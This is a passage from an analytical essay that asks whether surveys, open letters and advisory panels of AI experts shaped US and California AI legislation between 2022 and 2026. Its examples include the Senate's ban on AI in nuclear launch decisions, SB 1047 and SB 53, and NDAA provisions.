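| 8 June | Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduce a bill on military AI |
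| 10 June | The committee finishes its draft, which largely follows their bill |
| 15 July | IST's survey closes |
| September | IST publishes the results |

The committee acted about five weeks before the last respondents answered and about three months before anyone outside the project could read the results. If either influenced the other, it's more likely that the committee's draft affected the survey answers. Some people who responded after 10 June must have known about the draft, and a few may have answered with it in mind. If IST recorded when each person responded, a researcher could compare answers before and after that date. The comparison probably wouldn't show much for this question, because support was so close to 100 percent, but it could for more contested ones.

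The senators and the respondents probably agreed because both were endorsing a rule that already had wide support. In the foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write that policy already kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions. A survey taken in 2023 might well have found nearly the same majority, and Congress had a similar proposal before it that year.

The launch ban was proposed in 2023, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a plausible reason the committee put it in a draft in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the draft to that dispute. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance,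 and the Pentagon retaliated. Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policies.

The committee's vote is also a poor measure of support for the ban. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the whole bill passed by 18 votes to 9. One of the nine, Tim Kaine, said he couldn't support the bill unless the war in Iran ended or Congress authorised the war. The Republican majority had accepted the AI provisions into the draft, so the ban may have been less divisive than the vote suggests.

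The 96 percent result showed lawmakers that professionals agreed with a policy the government already had. A survey would have been more useful on questions the senators hadn't settled. For example, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and the committee left it out. If a survey published in May had found that most officials with nuclear experience supported or opposed that ban, the committee might have learned something new.

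### What followed the survey

IST's survey could still have affected later stages of the same bill. The House passed its version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, about three months after IST published its results, so negotiators had time to read them.

However, the fact that negotiators had time to read the survey isn't evidence that it influenced them. The launch ban was already in the Senate's draft, so finding it in a final law wouldn't show that the survey had helped. Better evidence would be a negotiator citing the survey to oppose the ban's removal, or a new clause that matched one of the survey's less predictable findings.

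The clearest follow-up was a meeting in October, where IST gathered people from industry, government and research. Verman and Karlen say it was held to examine the results and "identify the path forward". The officials who came were willing to spend time on the findings, which a citation alone would not show. But the survey covered topics from biological weapons to the speed of AI development, whereas the session for Brazilian mayors had recommended one simple policy. The October meeting therefore gave the survey an opportunity to influence policy, but it is not an example of the survey doing so.

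Shanahan and Reiner had hoped for a more direct use. In the foreword, they explain that the project's name, the AI Risk Barometer, alludes to the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942, as they tell the story, Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. That would be instrumental use in its purest form, because one person had an estimate of the risk, a limit on how much risk to accept, and the authority to stop.

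The IST survey differs from Compton's case. Its respondents gave very different estimates of the risk and different limits for it, and no official has to stop anything if the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Compton's question was also about physics, so his colleagues could work on it by calculation instead of voting. Shanahan and Reiner, who seem aware of this difficulty, describe the deepest finding as the gap between what the professionals have concluded and what their institutions have done. If they're right, another survey with the same conclusion is unlikely to close that gap.

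### Letters, statements and chosen advisers in California

In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess and limit the risk of catastrophic harm. When the bill reached the lower house, legislators received the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). It opened with three paragraphs from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction. The analysis later repeated the letter's words in calling the bill a strong framework for oversight.

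The letter was less than three weeks old. The state Senate had passed the bill in May, before the letter appeared, so the letter could not have led to it. The committee used the letter mainly to explain and defend the existing bill, which is symbolic use. The letter may also have won over some undecided members, but the analysis can't show that.

A committee has good reason to open with a letter. Employees who criticise their own industry take a personal risk, and they know things about the companies that outsiders don't. A letter also gives officials a stated position to quote. But it is weak evidence of wider opinion because it doesn't show how many people declined to sign. A thousand signatures could come from a field in which nearly everyone agrees or from one in which 95 percent of people refused to sign. A referral survey at least records the respondents who disagreed.

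Opponents of the bill also cited experts. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce, reported that AI researchers at several University of California campuses had signed a statement against the bill. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, who argued that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination. Legislators could therefore find researchers on either side, but they could not tell from either list of names which side was larger.

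A survey of a random sample of AI researchers could have answered that question only if it had asked about SB 1047. General concern about AI doesn't reliably predict support for a particular law. KQED reported that many of the prominent industry figures who dismissed the worries behind the bill as science fiction had raised safety concerns themselves. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have thought the risk was real but the bill was a bad way to reduce it. In either case, citing their earlier warnings in support of the bill would have misrepresented their views.

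Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then asked a group of experts to draft a framework for regulating advanced models. The legislature took up the subject again the next year with SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) introduced by describing these events. The bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0 and took effect in January 2026.

The working group is a more plausible example of instrumental use than any of the surveys. The governor requested its advice before the new bill existed, and its members could propose rules, explain them and respond to objections. The panel was small and handpicked, which left room for bias, since a governor who wanted a particular answer could choose members likely to give it. But the group didn't need to represent the profession, because its job was to produce a workable proposal that others could criticise.

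The opening lines of the SB 53 analysis also refer in passing to catastrophic harms that "many experts have warned of". The phrase doesn't show whether the writer had in mind a survey, an open letter or a general impression from the news. By 2025, the claim was apparently familiar enough for an official document to make it without support.

### Advocates and the defence bill

Advocacy groups can influence a law more directly by suggesting its text. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, as one of the few bills that Congress treats as essential to pass each year. This makes it an attractive place for AI rules. The version for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, including one that created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI.

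The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims some of the credit. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes a provision that had defence leaders track progress towards AGI, apparently the one that created this committee, and says the group "helped shape both House and Senate versions". Advocacy groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because donors want results. But this claim is specific, and anyone with access to ARI's draft language could check it against the law. A survey's influence is harder to check, because surveys seldom leave recognisable wording in a bill.

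These routes to influence also overlap. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter and later supported IST's survey. The Center for AI Safety published another statement in 2023, in which hundreds of experts and public figures called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. A legislator who hears about a letter, a poll and a bill may think that three independent groups have reached the same conclusion, when some of the same people were behind all three. The claims therefore support one another less than they seem to, though the overlap doesn't make any of them false.

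Asking expert panels about measures instead of probabilities can make them more useful to officials. In March 2026, RAND published *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a Delphi study in which 24 American experts considered which legal and policy measures would do most to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A legislator who has already decided to act can use a ranked list of measures, and the reasons behind it, more easily than another estimate of the danger, although a panel of 24 is far too small to represent the profession's views.

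### Two readings of the record

Polls of AI professionals may have slowly shaped which risks governments discuss. Congress named AI beside nuclear war and pandemics in the 2022 act, before either of the 2023 letters. By then, AI Impacts had reported for several years that the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent. Findings like this could have made human extinction a respectable topic for government documents, even if no official cited them. That would be conceptual use, which leaves few traces. The passing reference to expert warnings in the analysis of SB 53 fits this interpretation well.

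The other reading is that people mostly quote polls to support positions they already hold. RAND's conclusions would have been much the same without the four estimates. The Senate committee adopted its launch ban without IST's results, and California legislators had a bill before the letter that introduced it. Where an outside event seems to have prompted action, it was something other than a survey, such as the Anthropic dispute.

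The second reading fits these documents better, but they would look much the same if the first were true, because a search for citations would almost certainly miss an influence that works slowly and without them. The 2022 act doesn't settle the matter either. Warnings about AI had also been coming from books, think tanks and advocacy groups for years, and any of these could have brought the issue to Congress's attention.

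Interviews with the people who drafted the act could help show whether the 2016 survey influenced their decision to include AI. An interviewer could ask when AI first appeared on the list of threats, who proposed it and what that person had read. Memories are unreliable, and people like to think that evidence persuaded them, so the interviewer should also ask for early drafts and emails. If someone had cited the survey in a 2021 email as a reason to include AI, that would be better evidence of influence than many later reports that quote the same 5 percent figure.
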